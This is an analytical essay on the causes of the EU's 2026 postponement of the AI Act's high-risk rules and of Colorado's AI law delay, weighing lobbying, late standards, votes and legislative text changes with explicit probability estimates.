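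Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest Group Success in the European Union*, studied 70 laws that the Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. Business was less successful than citizen groups, largely because it was usually resisting changes that the Commission and Parliament wanted. By 2025 the Commission was itself proposing to lighten the rules, as business wanted. Business success there would be less surprising, but also harder to attribute to lobbying.

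### Who else wanted a delay

Calls for delay came from Europe as well as from American technology companies. In early July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The European AI Forum, which represents AI companies in Europe, said it had long demanded the postponement. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report shaped the EU's competitiveness agenda, also called for a pause, according to the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 29 September 2025* (2025).

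Governments had their own reasons for delay. In October 2025, national leaders in the European Council asked the Commission for more simplification packages, including one on digital rules. France and Germany also backed the general effort, according to Newswav's *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules*, though supporting simplification does not necessarily mean supporting this delay. In the Commission's consultations, public authorities shared the concern about timing. Many member states said they lacked the money and skilled staff to oversee AI.

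Small firms were less enthusiastic about changing the law, and the European Commission notes that many asked for guidance, support tools and subsidised assessments, not necessarily legal changes. Almost all the NGOs that replied opposed a delay, as did some standardisation bodies. The standardisation bodies' opposition is hard to reconcile with the official explanation, since a body that cannot finish its work on time would normally welcome more time. But the Commission does not name these bodies, and they may not have worked on the late standards.

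The order of public statements is more informative than the number of supporters. When the European companies published their letter in July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that there would be no pause and no grace period. The Commission already knew then that the standards were late, yet by November it was proposing a delay. Missing standards alone therefore seem unlikely to explain the change, although the Commission may have lost hope over the summer that enough of them would be ready. The change is also consistent with lobbying, pressure from governments, or a change of mind among senior officials. A spokesman's denial also doesn't reliably show what officials are discussing in private.

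### Comparing texts

Investigators can also compare an official draft, the submissions firms made in response and the next official version, to see whether the text moved towards what any firm had asked for. A handful of documents can be compared by hand. For *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013), Heike Klüver used software that estimates positions from word frequencies to study 2,696 interest groups and 56 Commission proposals. She found that a group's success depended heavily on the information, economic weight and public support of everyone on its side of the issue, which makes it hard to attribute a change to any single company.

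If a rule moves closer to a submission between drafts, that is better evidence of influence than similarity alone, because the earlier draft shows what officials intended before they read the submission. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 American federal rules and found that only comments from business affected the final rules.

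An agency can also cite a comment without acting on it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When an agency cited a comment, the binding text stayed the same about two-thirds of the time. Love thinks agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court.

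Tran and colleagues studied the evidence in public comments on AI. They collected 13,698 comments submitted in response to 40 requests for comment from ten American federal agencies, and kept 2,664 after removing short, duplicate and mass-campaign submissions. They then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the method against documents they had labelled by hand.

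In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as companies did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate. Trade associations, which often represent companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate, so companies may leave the more formal arguments to them. Of the 779 commenters, 38 organisations of several kinds accounted for 55 per cent of self-citation.

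These results count against one theory of industry influence, that firms overwhelm regulators with technical material in public comments. They don't show that firms have little influence, because the study did not measure any effect on regulators and many of the requests never led to a regulation. A company may also persuade an official with an unpublished cost estimate that contains no citations, much as the AI Pact companies gave the Commission figures that nobody else had.

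Similar wording is also weaker evidence of influence when everyone is discussing the same legal text. Any proposal to link the high-risk rules to the standards will contain the words "high-risk", "harmonised standards" and "months". An unusual phrase or a mistake that appears in both a lobbying paper and an official draft would be much harder to explain as coincidence.

### Testing the campaigners' analysis

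Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl went through the Commission's proposals on data protection and AI by hand and set each change beside quotations from the lobbying papers of large technology companies and their associations. On the delay, they quote CCIA, DIGITALEUROPE and Meta, which called it "critical to first pause the implementation and enforcement" of the Act. All three quotations come from the call for evidence, so they date from the weeks before the proposal.

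The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) finds that seven of the eight major changes it covers closely match industry positions. The method makes a high rate likely, because The Good Lobby started with what the Commission had proposed and then looked for companies that wanted it. Among hundreds of replies, most with a paper attached, somebody will have asked for almost any change that reduces the burden on business. A fairer test would start with everything the companies requested and count how much of it they got.

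Some requests clearly failed. Several large businesses asked the Commission to revise the threshold above which a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk, but the Commission did not change it. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) urged legislators to request a separate, fast-tracked law for the postponement, but they kept the postponement in the AI Omnibus.

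Some matches are also looser than they appear. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to abolish both the compulsory registration of AI systems and the databases. The Commission proposed dropping registration only for systems that their providers had judged not to be high-risk, which is much closer to what another association, Dot Europe, had requested.

The same is true of a data protection rule that lets a company refuse a person's unreasonable request for their data. In a paper from Germany's lobbying register, Google had asked the German government to support an exemption for requests that would take disproportionate effort. The Commission's version covers requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. Both would make refusal easier, but on different grounds. The example does show a lobbying route that would not appear in the Commission's meeting logs, because Google lobbied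 the German government, which then pressed for a change to the rule.

The most distinctive part of the associations' request for a delay was that it last until 12 months after standards became available. The Commission proposed 12 months for products but only six for stand-alone systems, and it added a backstop. Officials short of standards would have thought of waiting for them anyway, so the similarity between the request and the proposal is weak evidence of whether the delay came from influence or a capacity shortfall.

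Both organisations campaign against the proposals and end the analysis by urging readers to press Parliament to reject them. That gives them a reason to choose the most striking matches. But they link to the original papers, so anyone can check the quotations, and they sometimes report facts that weaken their own case. For example, they say insurers, not technology companies, were mainly responsible for the change to the rules on automated decisions.

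The analysis shows that large companies and their associations asked for the delay, in specific terms, before the Commission proposed it. This meets the requirement of deliberate industry action in Carpenter and Moss's test, but it does not show that the action was effective.

The Business and Human Rights Centre, which collects companies' answers to such allegations, invited eight of the companies and associations to respond. Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Information Technology Industry Council did not respond. Their silence is weak evidence either way, since a company has few reasons to help its critics whether or not they are right. DIGITALEUROPE and several others rejected claims by Corporate Europe Observatory, but the Centre reports this in connection with a later report about a different law, the proposed Digital Fairness Act.

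The Commission had already said in the November staff document that worries about the timetable came from businesses of all sizes and from public authorities. It also said that it had chosen workshop participants to ensure a balance of profiles.

### Pressure from Washington

The two campaign groups also blame the Trump administration for the delay. Vice-President JD Vance attacked excessive AI regulation at a summit in Paris in February 2025, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory, but neither man singled out the start date of the high-risk rules.

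A company can warn that it will withdraw a product or invest elsewhere, while the American government can raise tariffs on European cars or cast doubt on its military commitments. Government pressure also leaves fewer public records, because diplomats do not sign the lobbying register and notes of trade talks usually stay secret for years. The lack of a public request from Washington is therefore weak evidence that there was no pressure.

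The Commission's choice of which rules to postpone is a better clue to whether American pressure was the main cause. It postponed the high-risk rules, which also bind European banks, employers and machine makers, and left in force the rules for general-purpose AI, which fall mostly on American companies. If American pressure had been the main cause, the general-purpose rules would have been the obvious ones to postpone. The US government, perhaps at the request of American companies, may still have made officials more willing to reopen the Act at all.

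### What better evidence would look like

The most useful evidence would be a series of dated drafts from inside the Commission. It would be strong evidence of influence if a draft from early September 2025 kept the August 2026 date and the next one, written days after a meeting with trade associations, tied the date to the standards in the associations' own words. If a spring draft already included the delay, the autumn submissions cannot have caused it, though earlier lobbying might have. DIGITALEUROPE says it had led industry calls to simplify the Act since early 2025 and published detailed recommendations in June.

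Transparency International proposed in 2015 that every EU institution publish a "legislative footprint", a record of all meetings and other input that had influenced a law. To be useful for judging delays, the record would need to include requests that officials turned down, contacts with junior staff, and papers that firms handed over.

Until something like that exists, investigators can ask for particular documents, such as any note explaining why the Commission chose December 2027. In the autumn of 2025 the standards bodies were aiming for the last quarter of 2026, and adding a year for companies to adapt gives roughly December 2027. A note containing this calculation, written before the associations sent in their requests, would favour the official explanation. An earlier draft with a shorter delay would favour the campaigners' explanation if no new information about the standards accounted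 for the extra months.

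## Reading votes and changes to the legal text

Whatever made the Commission propose a delay, the high-risk rules would have started in August 2026 if Parliament and the Council had not voted for later dates. Their votes are public, as are several documents showing how the text changed before it became law. These changes are better evidence of what caused the delay than the votes are.

### How the AI Omnibus passed

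| Date | Step | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission publishes its proposal | |
| 13 March 2026 | National ambassadors agree the Council's negotiating position | |
| 18 March | Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees back a draft | 101–9–8 |
| 26 March | The full Parliament adopts its negotiating position | 569–45–23 |
| 7 May | Negotiators reach a deal | |
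| 2 June | The two committees back the deal | 93–4–15 |
| 16 June | Parliament approves the law | 423–57–174 |
| 29 June | The Council approves the law | |

The committee figures come from two Agence Europe news reports, *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted* and *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The March plenary figures come from the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and Parliament confirmed the June result in a second press release.

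Negotiators had expected to finish in late April, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, but could not agree on how to treat products that already fall under EU safety laws. Parliament and the Council had both settled on the new start dates of December 2027 and August 2028 before the talks began, so the dates were not the obstacle.

The Council's final vote is weak evidence of what governments wanted. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) shows that ministers adopted the law at a meeting on employment, social policy and health, five days after the ambassadors had cleared it. Those ministers were unlikely to reopen a deal on AI. The drafts that officials negotiated over the winter show governments' preferences more clearly.

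### What the June vote shows and hides

The European Parliament roll-call data, which the website HowTheyVote.eu compiles, give this breakdown by political group:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
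| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots for Europe (nationalist right) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Non-attached | 9 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 423 | 57 | 174 |

Another 64 members did not vote.

Most members voted with their group, so the 167 votes from the European People's Party are closer to one group decision than to 167 separate judgements about whether the standards were ready. An investigator who wants to know what shaped that decision should look at the few members who negotiated for the group.

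When members break with their political group, the pattern of their votes can suggest why. Of the 73 French members who voted, 57 abstained, about a third of all abstentions. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that the French delegations in both Renew and the Socialists largely abstained, while most of their colleagues from other countries voted in favour. This seems to reflect national politics, though we cannot tell from the vote alone which national concern was responsible.

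An abstention can come from a group that wanted more simplification rather than one that mildly opposed the delay. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the ECR, said his group would abstain because the law did too little to simplify the rules, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Renew, the Patriots and Europe of Sovereign Nations made the same complaint. The Greens and The Left objected that there had been no need to reopen the AI Act and that the EU had "yielded to blackmail". Most of Renew and most of the Greens still voted for the law, so a "yes" could come from someone who wanted far more deregulation or from someone who wanted none.

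Support fell by 146 votes between March and June, while abstentions rose by 151. Since the start dates were the same both times, the fall was probably a reaction to other parts of the deal.

Members also could not vote on the postponement separately, because a single text combined it with a popular ban on AI tools for making sexual deepfakes. The Patriots asked Parliament to reject the deal and lost by 468 votes to 135, with 51 abstentions. The ECR had tabled amendments, but Pisonero Hernández reports that they never came to a vote because a majority backed the compromise.

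At least 78 of the 135 members who had voted to reject the deal did not later vote against the law itself. The approaching deadline may explain some of this. The final vote was 47 days before the high-risk rules were due to start, so if members who thought the law eased the rules too little had defeated it, the strict rules would have started on the original date.

A deadline can lead members to vote for a much longer delay than they want. Suppose a member's ideal delay is *d* months, and the member dislikes an outcome more the further it is from *d*. If the only options are 16 months and no delay, the member votes for 16 whenever *d* is more than 8, because 16 is then closer to *d* than zero is. If the member also thinks a last-minute failure would cause confusion as bad as being six months further from the ideal, the threshold falls to 5. A large majority can therefore vote for a 16-month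 delay even if most members would prefer six months.

Whoever controls the timing also has some of this power. The Commission published its proposal less than nine months before the old start date, and each month of negotiation made the proposal harder to reject. The effect would have been the same if the Commission had acted late because it was still hoping the standards would arrive.

Near-unanimous votes, such as the 101–9–8 in committee, are even weaker evidence of cause. A result like that would be about equally likely if the standards were plainly not ready, if lobbyists had won over the main groups, or if national governments had done so. The lead negotiators gave different reasons for supporting the law. Michael McNamara of Renew spoke of legal certainty, while Arba Kokalari of the European People's Party said they were "pressing the pause button on the AI Act" to make it easier to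 build technology companies in Europe. Kokalari's reason would apply even if every standard had been finished.

### Donations, meetings and votes

In countries where companies or their executives can give money to politicians, they tend to give it to those who already agree with them. Critics often point out that the politicians who received the most voted the industry's way, but this is weaker evidence of industry influence than it seems.

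In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, 50 support an industry's position and 50 oppose it. The industry donates to 40 supporters and 10 opponents, and every member then votes as they had already planned. Of the members who received money, 80 per cent (40 of 50) vote with the industry, compared with 20 per cent (10 of 50) of those who did not. The two groups differ by 60 percentage points even though the donations changed no votes.

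A better test is to follow the same politicians over time and check whether their positions changed after they received money, compared with similar colleagues who received none. Even this can miss influence, because donors may be paying for effort rather than votes. An ally who spends a month drafting an amendment is worth more to them than one who only turns up to vote. Published meetings between lobbyists and members of the European Parliament call for the same caution, since lobbyists also spend a lot of time with members who already agree with them.

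### When heavy lobbying failed

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a large budget bill. The House of Representatives had passed a ten-year ban in May, and the Senate's version tied a ban to federal broadband money. Large technology companies had lobbied for the ban, while state officials from both parties and child-safety groups had lobbied against it.

The result is evidence against the idea that the AI industry gets whatever it pays for, but the margin exaggerates the opposition. Senator Ted Cruz had championed the ban but voted to remove it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who proposed the removal, had agreed with Cruz on a weaker five-year version only days earlier, then withdrew her support. Once that compromise collapsed, the ban's remaining supporters had little to gain from voting to keep it, since they were going to lose. A vote on the compromise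 two days earlier might have been close.

The defeat also doesn't show that the lobbying had no effect, because the ban passed one chamber and almost made it into the final law. Its supporters were at a disadvantage, since the ban would fail if Congress did nothing, but supporters of the EU delay faced the same disadvantage and won.

### Why lawmakers chose fixed dates

Under the European Commission's proposal, the high-risk rules would have started six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that adequate support was available. The Commission told national officials in December 2025 that this support could be harmonised standards, common specifications or its own guidelines. If it had made no decision by 2 June 2027, the rules would have applied to stand-alone systems from the backstop date of 2 December 2027.

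The Commission argued that the old timetable had failed because it did not depend on how the work was going. It said that tying the start to the work's progress would correct this, and that the backstop dates would give firms enough certainty.

The Council's presidency, the government that chairs its meetings, quickly disagreed. In a note to national officials dated 23 January 2026, it proposed making the two backstop dates the actual start dates, "in the interest of legal certainty and predictability for the market". Fergurson and Sochacka (2026) note in *Plenary round-up* that Parliament also preferred fixed deadlines.

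The Commission's version would have made the compliance date too hard to predict. A company developing a hiring system in the summer of 2026 would not have known whether it had to comply in early 2027 or that December, and it might have got only six months' notice. The date would also have depended on the Commission's judgement of whether its own guidelines were good enough. Everyone with an interest in the date would then have lobbied the officials making that judgement, with much less publicity than a vote attracts.

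The disadvantage is that the final law allows only the longest delay the Commission had proposed. The rules can no longer start early if the standards and guidelines are ready early, as they could have under the proposal.

Industry influence does not explain this choice very well, because business was divided and lawmakers who simply followed industry could have gone either way. CCIA Europe wanted the fixed dates. SME United wanted the start of the rules tied to the standards, and two telecoms associations, Connect Europe and GSMA, wanted the rules to start a year after the standards were in place, according to Niestadt. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, also supported tying the start to the standards.

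### What moved and what stayed

If missing standards caused the changes, we would expect lawmakers to have changed only the provisions that depended on standards. Readers can check this in the proposal and final text of the AI Omnibus.

| Provision | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules | Conditional start, with backstop dates of December 2027 and August 2028 | Fixed start on the backstop dates |
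| General-purpose AI rules | No change of date | No change of date |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | Six extra months, to February 2027 | Four extra months, to 2 December 2026 |
| AI literacy | Firms lose their duty, and the Commission and governments must encourage literacy | Firms must support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level |
| Registration of systems that providers judge exempt from the high-risk rules | Abolished | Kept, with less information required |
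| AI in machinery | Guidelines on how the two laws fit together | Machinery safety law takes over, with matching AI requirements due by August 2028 |
| National test sandboxes | Deadline stays at August 2026 | August 2027 |
| AI tools for sexual deepfakes | Nothing | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

The general-purpose AI rules are the best evidence for the official explanation. They apply to some of the richest companies in the world, several of which wanted a pause, but lawmakers did not change the dates, including August 2026, when the Commission can start fining model providers. These rules had a code of practice to support them, while the high-risk rules had almost nothing, so this is what one would expect if readiness was the main concern. If industry influence was the main cause of delay, the outcome is still somewhat less surprising than it looks. The duties had applied since August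 2025, and it is harder to suspend a rule that firms already follow than to postpone one that they don't.

The marking rules also went against industry. The Commission proposed a grace period of six months and CCIA Europe asked for a year, but lawmakers allowed only four months. The delay to the sandboxes is more likely due to overstretched national administrations than to lobbying. Firms had little reason to want these supervised test schemes later, and the governments that have to set them up also vote in the Council. In March the presidency proposed giving governments until December 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), but they settled for August 2027.

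The rest of the table is harder to reconcile with the official account.

#### AI literacy

The original Act required companies that provide or use AI to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. No harmonised standard was missing for this duty, which had applied since February 2025. The Commission wanted to remove the duty because its wording was vague but firms could still face fines, and because it considered one rule for all companies ineffective.

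The Commission estimated that this change, which had nothing to do with unfinished standards, would save businesses more than any other AI amendment. It would save €222.75 million a year, more than half of the €429.5 million maximum for all the AI amendments. Moving the high-risk dates would save at most €204 million.

In a joint opinion, the EU's data protection board and supervisor recommended keeping the AI literacy duty on companies and adding any new duty on governments to it (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The European Parliament put a duty on providers back into its March position, and the final law covers both providers and the organisations that use AI. But firms now only have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, which will be much harder to enforce than the original duty.

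#### Registration

Providers of AI systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring can decide that the high-risk rules do not apply if a system does only narrow or preparatory tasks. The original Act required them to register these systems in a public database. The Commission's proposal would have abolished this requirement as a disproportionate burden. Providers would still have had to document their reasoning, and authorities could have asked to see it, but the public would not have known which companies had exempted their systems.

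The Council's presidency restored the duty in January and removed two of the required entries. Lawmakers kept that version. Civil society groups sent legislators a letter asking for the duty in February, so the letter may have helped in Parliament but cannot have caused the Council's change. The data protection bodies' opinion is a more plausible cause, as it was published three days before the presidency's note. But three days is a short time, and in the note the presidency credits those bodies with other changes, not this one.

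#### Machinery

The Commission had planned only to publish guidelines on how the AI Act and the machinery law fit together, and had not proposed taking machinery out of the Act's main rules. On 12 March 2026, several business organisations asked Parliament and the Council to go much further and regulate AI through sectoral laws in every industry that already had product safety rules.

They got part of what they wanted. Machinery moves from the AI Act to its own safety law. For other products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where firms can skip a requirement of the AI Act because another law already gives equal protection. Negotiators missed the late-April deadline over this subject, so they evidently cared about it more than about the dates.

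McNamara had earlier told Soares that shifting AI rules into sectoral laws could delay standards and lead to deregulation. He later called the final change limited and said it had clear safeguards. The main safeguard requires the Commission to write matching AI requirements into the machinery law in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission is late, AI in machinery could go without those requirements for a while. Lawmakers worried mainly about missed deadlines would have had reason to avoid creating another deadline that could be missed.

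The narrower definition of a safety component was also not in the Commission's proposal. Like the machinery change, the new definition reduces the number of products fully subject to the high-risk rules, whether or not the standards are ready.

#### Sexual deepfakes

Parliament and the Council added one major new restriction. After a scandal over sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, they banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and whose provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Organisations and people who use AI professionally may not use a system to make such images either, but the Act does not cover purely personal use.

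A legislature that was doing whatever AI companies wanted would probably not have added this ban. But few companies would publicly defend the tools it covers, so it was not a very hard test of lawmakers' independence. It also gave reluctant members a reason to vote for the whole package.

Providers had about five months to prepare for the ban, and they will have to judge for themselves what counts as a "reasonable and adequate" safeguard, with no harmonised standard to guide them. Lawmakers were evidently willing to start an AI rule without a standard when they considered it urgent. The ban is much simpler than the rules for high-risk systems, but it weakens the claim that a lack of standards left lawmakers no choice but to delay those rules.

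### Systems sold before the deadline

The exemption for systems already on the market makes the start date of the high-risk rules more important. Under the AI Omnibus, the exemption depends on when the provider first put that type and model on the EU market. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a hiring system on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. A competitor that launches two days later has to comply from the start. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

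Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, told Soares that a hiring system launched before the new date might stay outside the law indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of Parliament, called the exemption a loophole and warned that it rewards companies for rushing out their riskiest systems, because those would otherwise face the most duties.

How much this matters depends on how often companies redesign their products. Suppose 100 new types of high-risk system reach the market each month. A 16-month delay then adds 1,600 exempt types. If companies significantly redesign a fifth of the remainder each year, about 820 are still exempt three years later. AI products change quickly, so the true rate may be higher. But a company that wants to keep its exemption has a reason to hold back improvements, including ones that would make the system safer.

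The exemption was in the original Act, with a cut-off of 2 August 2026. Lawmakers replaced that date with a reference to the new start dates. In its proposal, the Commission had presented its changes to this article as a consequence of the new timetable. Lawmakers could have kept the old cut-off while giving companies until December 2027 to comply. A system launched in early 2027 would then have had to meet the rules once they began.

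There is a respectable argument for the change, because companies would otherwise have had to design systems in 2026 and then rebuild them to meet standards that did not yet exist. But late standards are a much stronger reason for giving companies more time than for permanently exempting systems launched during that time. The change shows at least that lawmakers gave low priority to limiting the lasting effects of the delay.

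### Why the EU delayed: a verdict

The percentages below are based on judgement rather than calculation, and someone who weighs the same evidence differently could reasonably change most of them by 10 or 15 points.

Unfinished groundwork almost certainly contributed to the decision to delay. The standards were already late when the public campaign for a pause began, many governments had not set up their authorities, and no standard had legal effect by the original start date. The data protection bodies EDPB and EDPS were worried about the postponement, but even they accepted that some of the reasons for it "might be deemed at least partially objective".

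The best argument against relying on missing standards to explain the delay is that the EU had alternatives. The Commission reminded governments in December that companies can comply without standards, and it was preparing guidelines to use in their place. Lawmakers could have started the rules on time and told authorities to advise companies for the first year instead of fining them. Missing standards also don't easily explain why the Commission ruled out a pause in July and then proposed one in November.

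Both causes therefore probably played a part. There is about a 90 per cent chance that unfinished groundwork contributed to the delay, and about a 75 per cent chance that industry pressure did. The chance that the rules would have started on time without industry pressure is lower, at about 35 per cent, because national governments had their own reasons for wanting a delay, and starting with one standard finished and many authorities not yet in place would have been awkward for everyone.

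The length of the delay is the hardest part to explain. The chosen date for stand-alone systems is a year after the standards bodies' target of late 2026. Companies had asked for a year to adapt, while the Commission thought six months was enough. But most of the standards were still unfinished in October 2026, so the Commission's formula might have produced much the same date. There is perhaps a 55 per cent chance that industry pressure lengthened the delay.

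The official reason for the switch to fixed dates, predictability, is convincing. Parliament and the Council both wanted it, they had an obvious interest in not leaving the decision to the Commission, and business was split. The case for industry influence rests mainly on CCIA Europe's request for the same dates, but the Commission had already published those dates as backstops. There is about an 80 per cent chance that predictability was the main reason.

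It is about 90 per cent likely that missing standards were not the main cause of the changes to literacy, registration, machinery and safety components. Defenders of these changes can say that the Commission was carrying out an announced programme of cutting red tape, with the support of elected governments and most of Parliament. Critics can answer that companies had asked for several of the changes and that the programme was a response to business complaints. The critics' strongest example is the machinery provision, which the Commission had not proposed and which lawmakers added after industry had asked for a broader version. It is about 70 per cent likely that lobbying affected that provision. For literacy and registration, lawmakers gave companies less than the Commission had offered, which is hard to reconcile with regulatory capture in the narrow sense.

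## Working through a full case: Colorado's AI law

Colorado's 2024 AI law was the first broad US state law on using AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It did not rely on technical standards, so nobody could blame late standards for its delay. Legislators postponed the law once, then replaced it with a weaker one before any of the original duties applied.

| Date | Event | Start date afterwards |
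|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Governor Jared Polis signs the law, SB 24-205 | 1 February 2026 |
| Spring 2025 | A bill to amend and delay it fails, as does a last-minute attempt just to postpone it | Unchanged |
| August 2025 | A rewrite collapses in a special session, and legislators pass only a delay | 30 June 2026 |
| December 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws | Unchanged |
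| April 2026 | Elon Musk's company xAI sues, and a federal court halts enforcement | Unchanged on paper |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs a replacement, SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 |

If legislators had done nothing, the existing date would have stayed in place each time. The August postponement and the 2026 replacement were separate decisions and probably had different causes.

### What the law would have cost the state

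Polis called the August session mainly to fill a $750 million shortfall that federal tax changes had left in the state budget, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025). He added the AI law to the agenda partly because of its cost, though even the highest figure given for that cost was less than one per cent of the shortfall. *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*, by the law firm Taft, reports that his budget director estimated state agencies would spend $2.5 million to $5 million a year complying, and that Polis mentioned a figure of up to $6 million.

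Representative Brianna Titone, who co-sponsored the 2024 law, told Denver7, a local television station, that she did not understand the estimate. She pointed to the law's fiscal note, in which the legislature's nonpartisan staff estimate what a bill will cost the state. The staff had included no money for any agency, but they had assumed that the law would not apply to the state's existing computer systems. The Judicial Department disagreed at the time and wanted $673,957 and 7.6 full-time posts, mostly for probation services (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, 2024).

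The department later asked for seven positions and received half of one, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025). No other agency had received money for the law by then, although software companies had been adding generative AI to products the state already used. Some of the cost was therefore real, even if the estimate in the millions was too high.

A Republican bill in the special session would have repealed the law completely. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-008 Fiscal Note* (2025) estimated that repeal would save only $66,745 a year, the cost of the half-post at the courts. This small saving doesn't refute the cost argument, because it includes only money the legislature had budgeted, which may be less than agencies would have had to spend.

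Legislators' use of the extra time is better evidence. Postponing an annual cost of $5 million by five months saves about $2 million once. If money was the problem, we would expect the legislature to have funded the agencies or postponed only the state's own duties. It did neither, and it gave private companies the same five months, though their compliance costs the state nothing.

### Who lobbied, and on which side

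FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the lobbying registrations on the 2024 bill, which cover about 90 organisations, not counting state agencies. Only one, Consumer Reports, registered in support of the bill. Fifteen registered against it at some point, and the others were seeking amendments or monitoring it.

Four of the 15 opponents were unions, most of which later changed their position. Another was a lobbying firm listed as the client of other lobbyists. Most of the remaining ten were chambers of commerce and similar local business groups. Google, Microsoft and TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, registered as seeking amendments, so a count of supporters and opponents would miss most of the technology industry's lobbying. The ACLU of Colorado, a civil liberties group, also registered as seeking amendments, though presumably different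 ones.

Lobbying figures for the special session have become distorted. Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act* quotes a count by the news site Axios of roughly 150 lobbyists, hired by more than 100 companies and organisations to shape the main bill. Bzdek's newspaper column *The big winner of the special session?* (2025) attributed all 150 to the tech industry, but the count covered lobbyists on every side. FastDemocracy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025) lists two lobbyists for the ACLU of Colorado registered in support on the first day alone.

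The negotiations are more informative than the headcount. The main bill would have rewritten the law to focus on transparency, and it passed two Senate committees by one vote each. On Sunday 24 August, leading Democrats told colleagues they had the outline of a deal with consumer advocates, some technology companies and others. KUNC reports that the deal was falling apart by Monday morning, mainly over how far companies should be liable when their AI discriminates. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had led the 2024 law through the Senate, said that business, consumer advocates, labour and educators had agreed, but "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability". He then replaced the rewrite with a new start date for the law.

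Rodriguez had just lost a negotiation and had reason to blame the other side. But his account fits the subject of the dispute, and KUNC reports that technology leaders and the governor had hoped for a delay. The Colorado Technology Association and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce welcomed the delay. Titone took her name off the bill in protest.

The governor's decision to call legislators back in August 2025, with the AI law on the agenda, seems to have affected the timing of the delay at least as much as lobbying did. Businesses had been complaining about the law since 2024, yet the attempt to postpone it in the spring of 2025 failed. By August the start date was closer, the state had a budget crisis, and lobbying may have been heavier.

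### The governor's doubts

Polis signed the law "with reservations" and urged industry leaders and others to "fine tune the provisions" before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). A week later, a group of business associations wrote to thank him for his concerns and to say that the legislature had not addressed most of their own (AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024)).

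Polis had expressed his doubts before the letter, so it cannot have caused them. Earlier lobbying might have, since the Consumer Technology Association and others had urged him to reject the bill. But the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that he later publicly supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation, which suggests a settled view.

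Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have enforced the law, is a more surprising critic. He opposed the federal moratorium, so he was not against state AI laws in general. Yet shortly before Polis announced the special session, Weiser called the law "really problematic" and warned that it could push businesses elsewhere, according to the law firm Clark Hill's *Colorado AI Law Update*. About 200 business leaders had also written to the governor about the law, and Weiser may have been repeating their argument. If his office had been unable to enforce the law, we would expect him to have asked for more staff, but he does not seem to have done so.

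The replacement also drew more support from legislators than the 2024 law had. It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The 2024 law had passed by 28–7 and 41–22, according to LegiScan's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). (FastDemocracy also lists a 35–0 Senate vote from 2024, but that was a vote to accept the House's amendments.) Mark Baisley, who had sponsored the repeal bill, and Titone, who had protested against the delay, both co-sponsored the replacement.

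A weaker law was easier for the old law's opponents to support, and by May the old law's defenders had few good alternatives, so the larger majorities do not show that AI regulation had become more popular.

### The executive order and the lawsuit

In an executive order of December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination by name. In April 2026 xAI sued the state, arguing that parts of the law violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. The Justice Department then moved to join the case.

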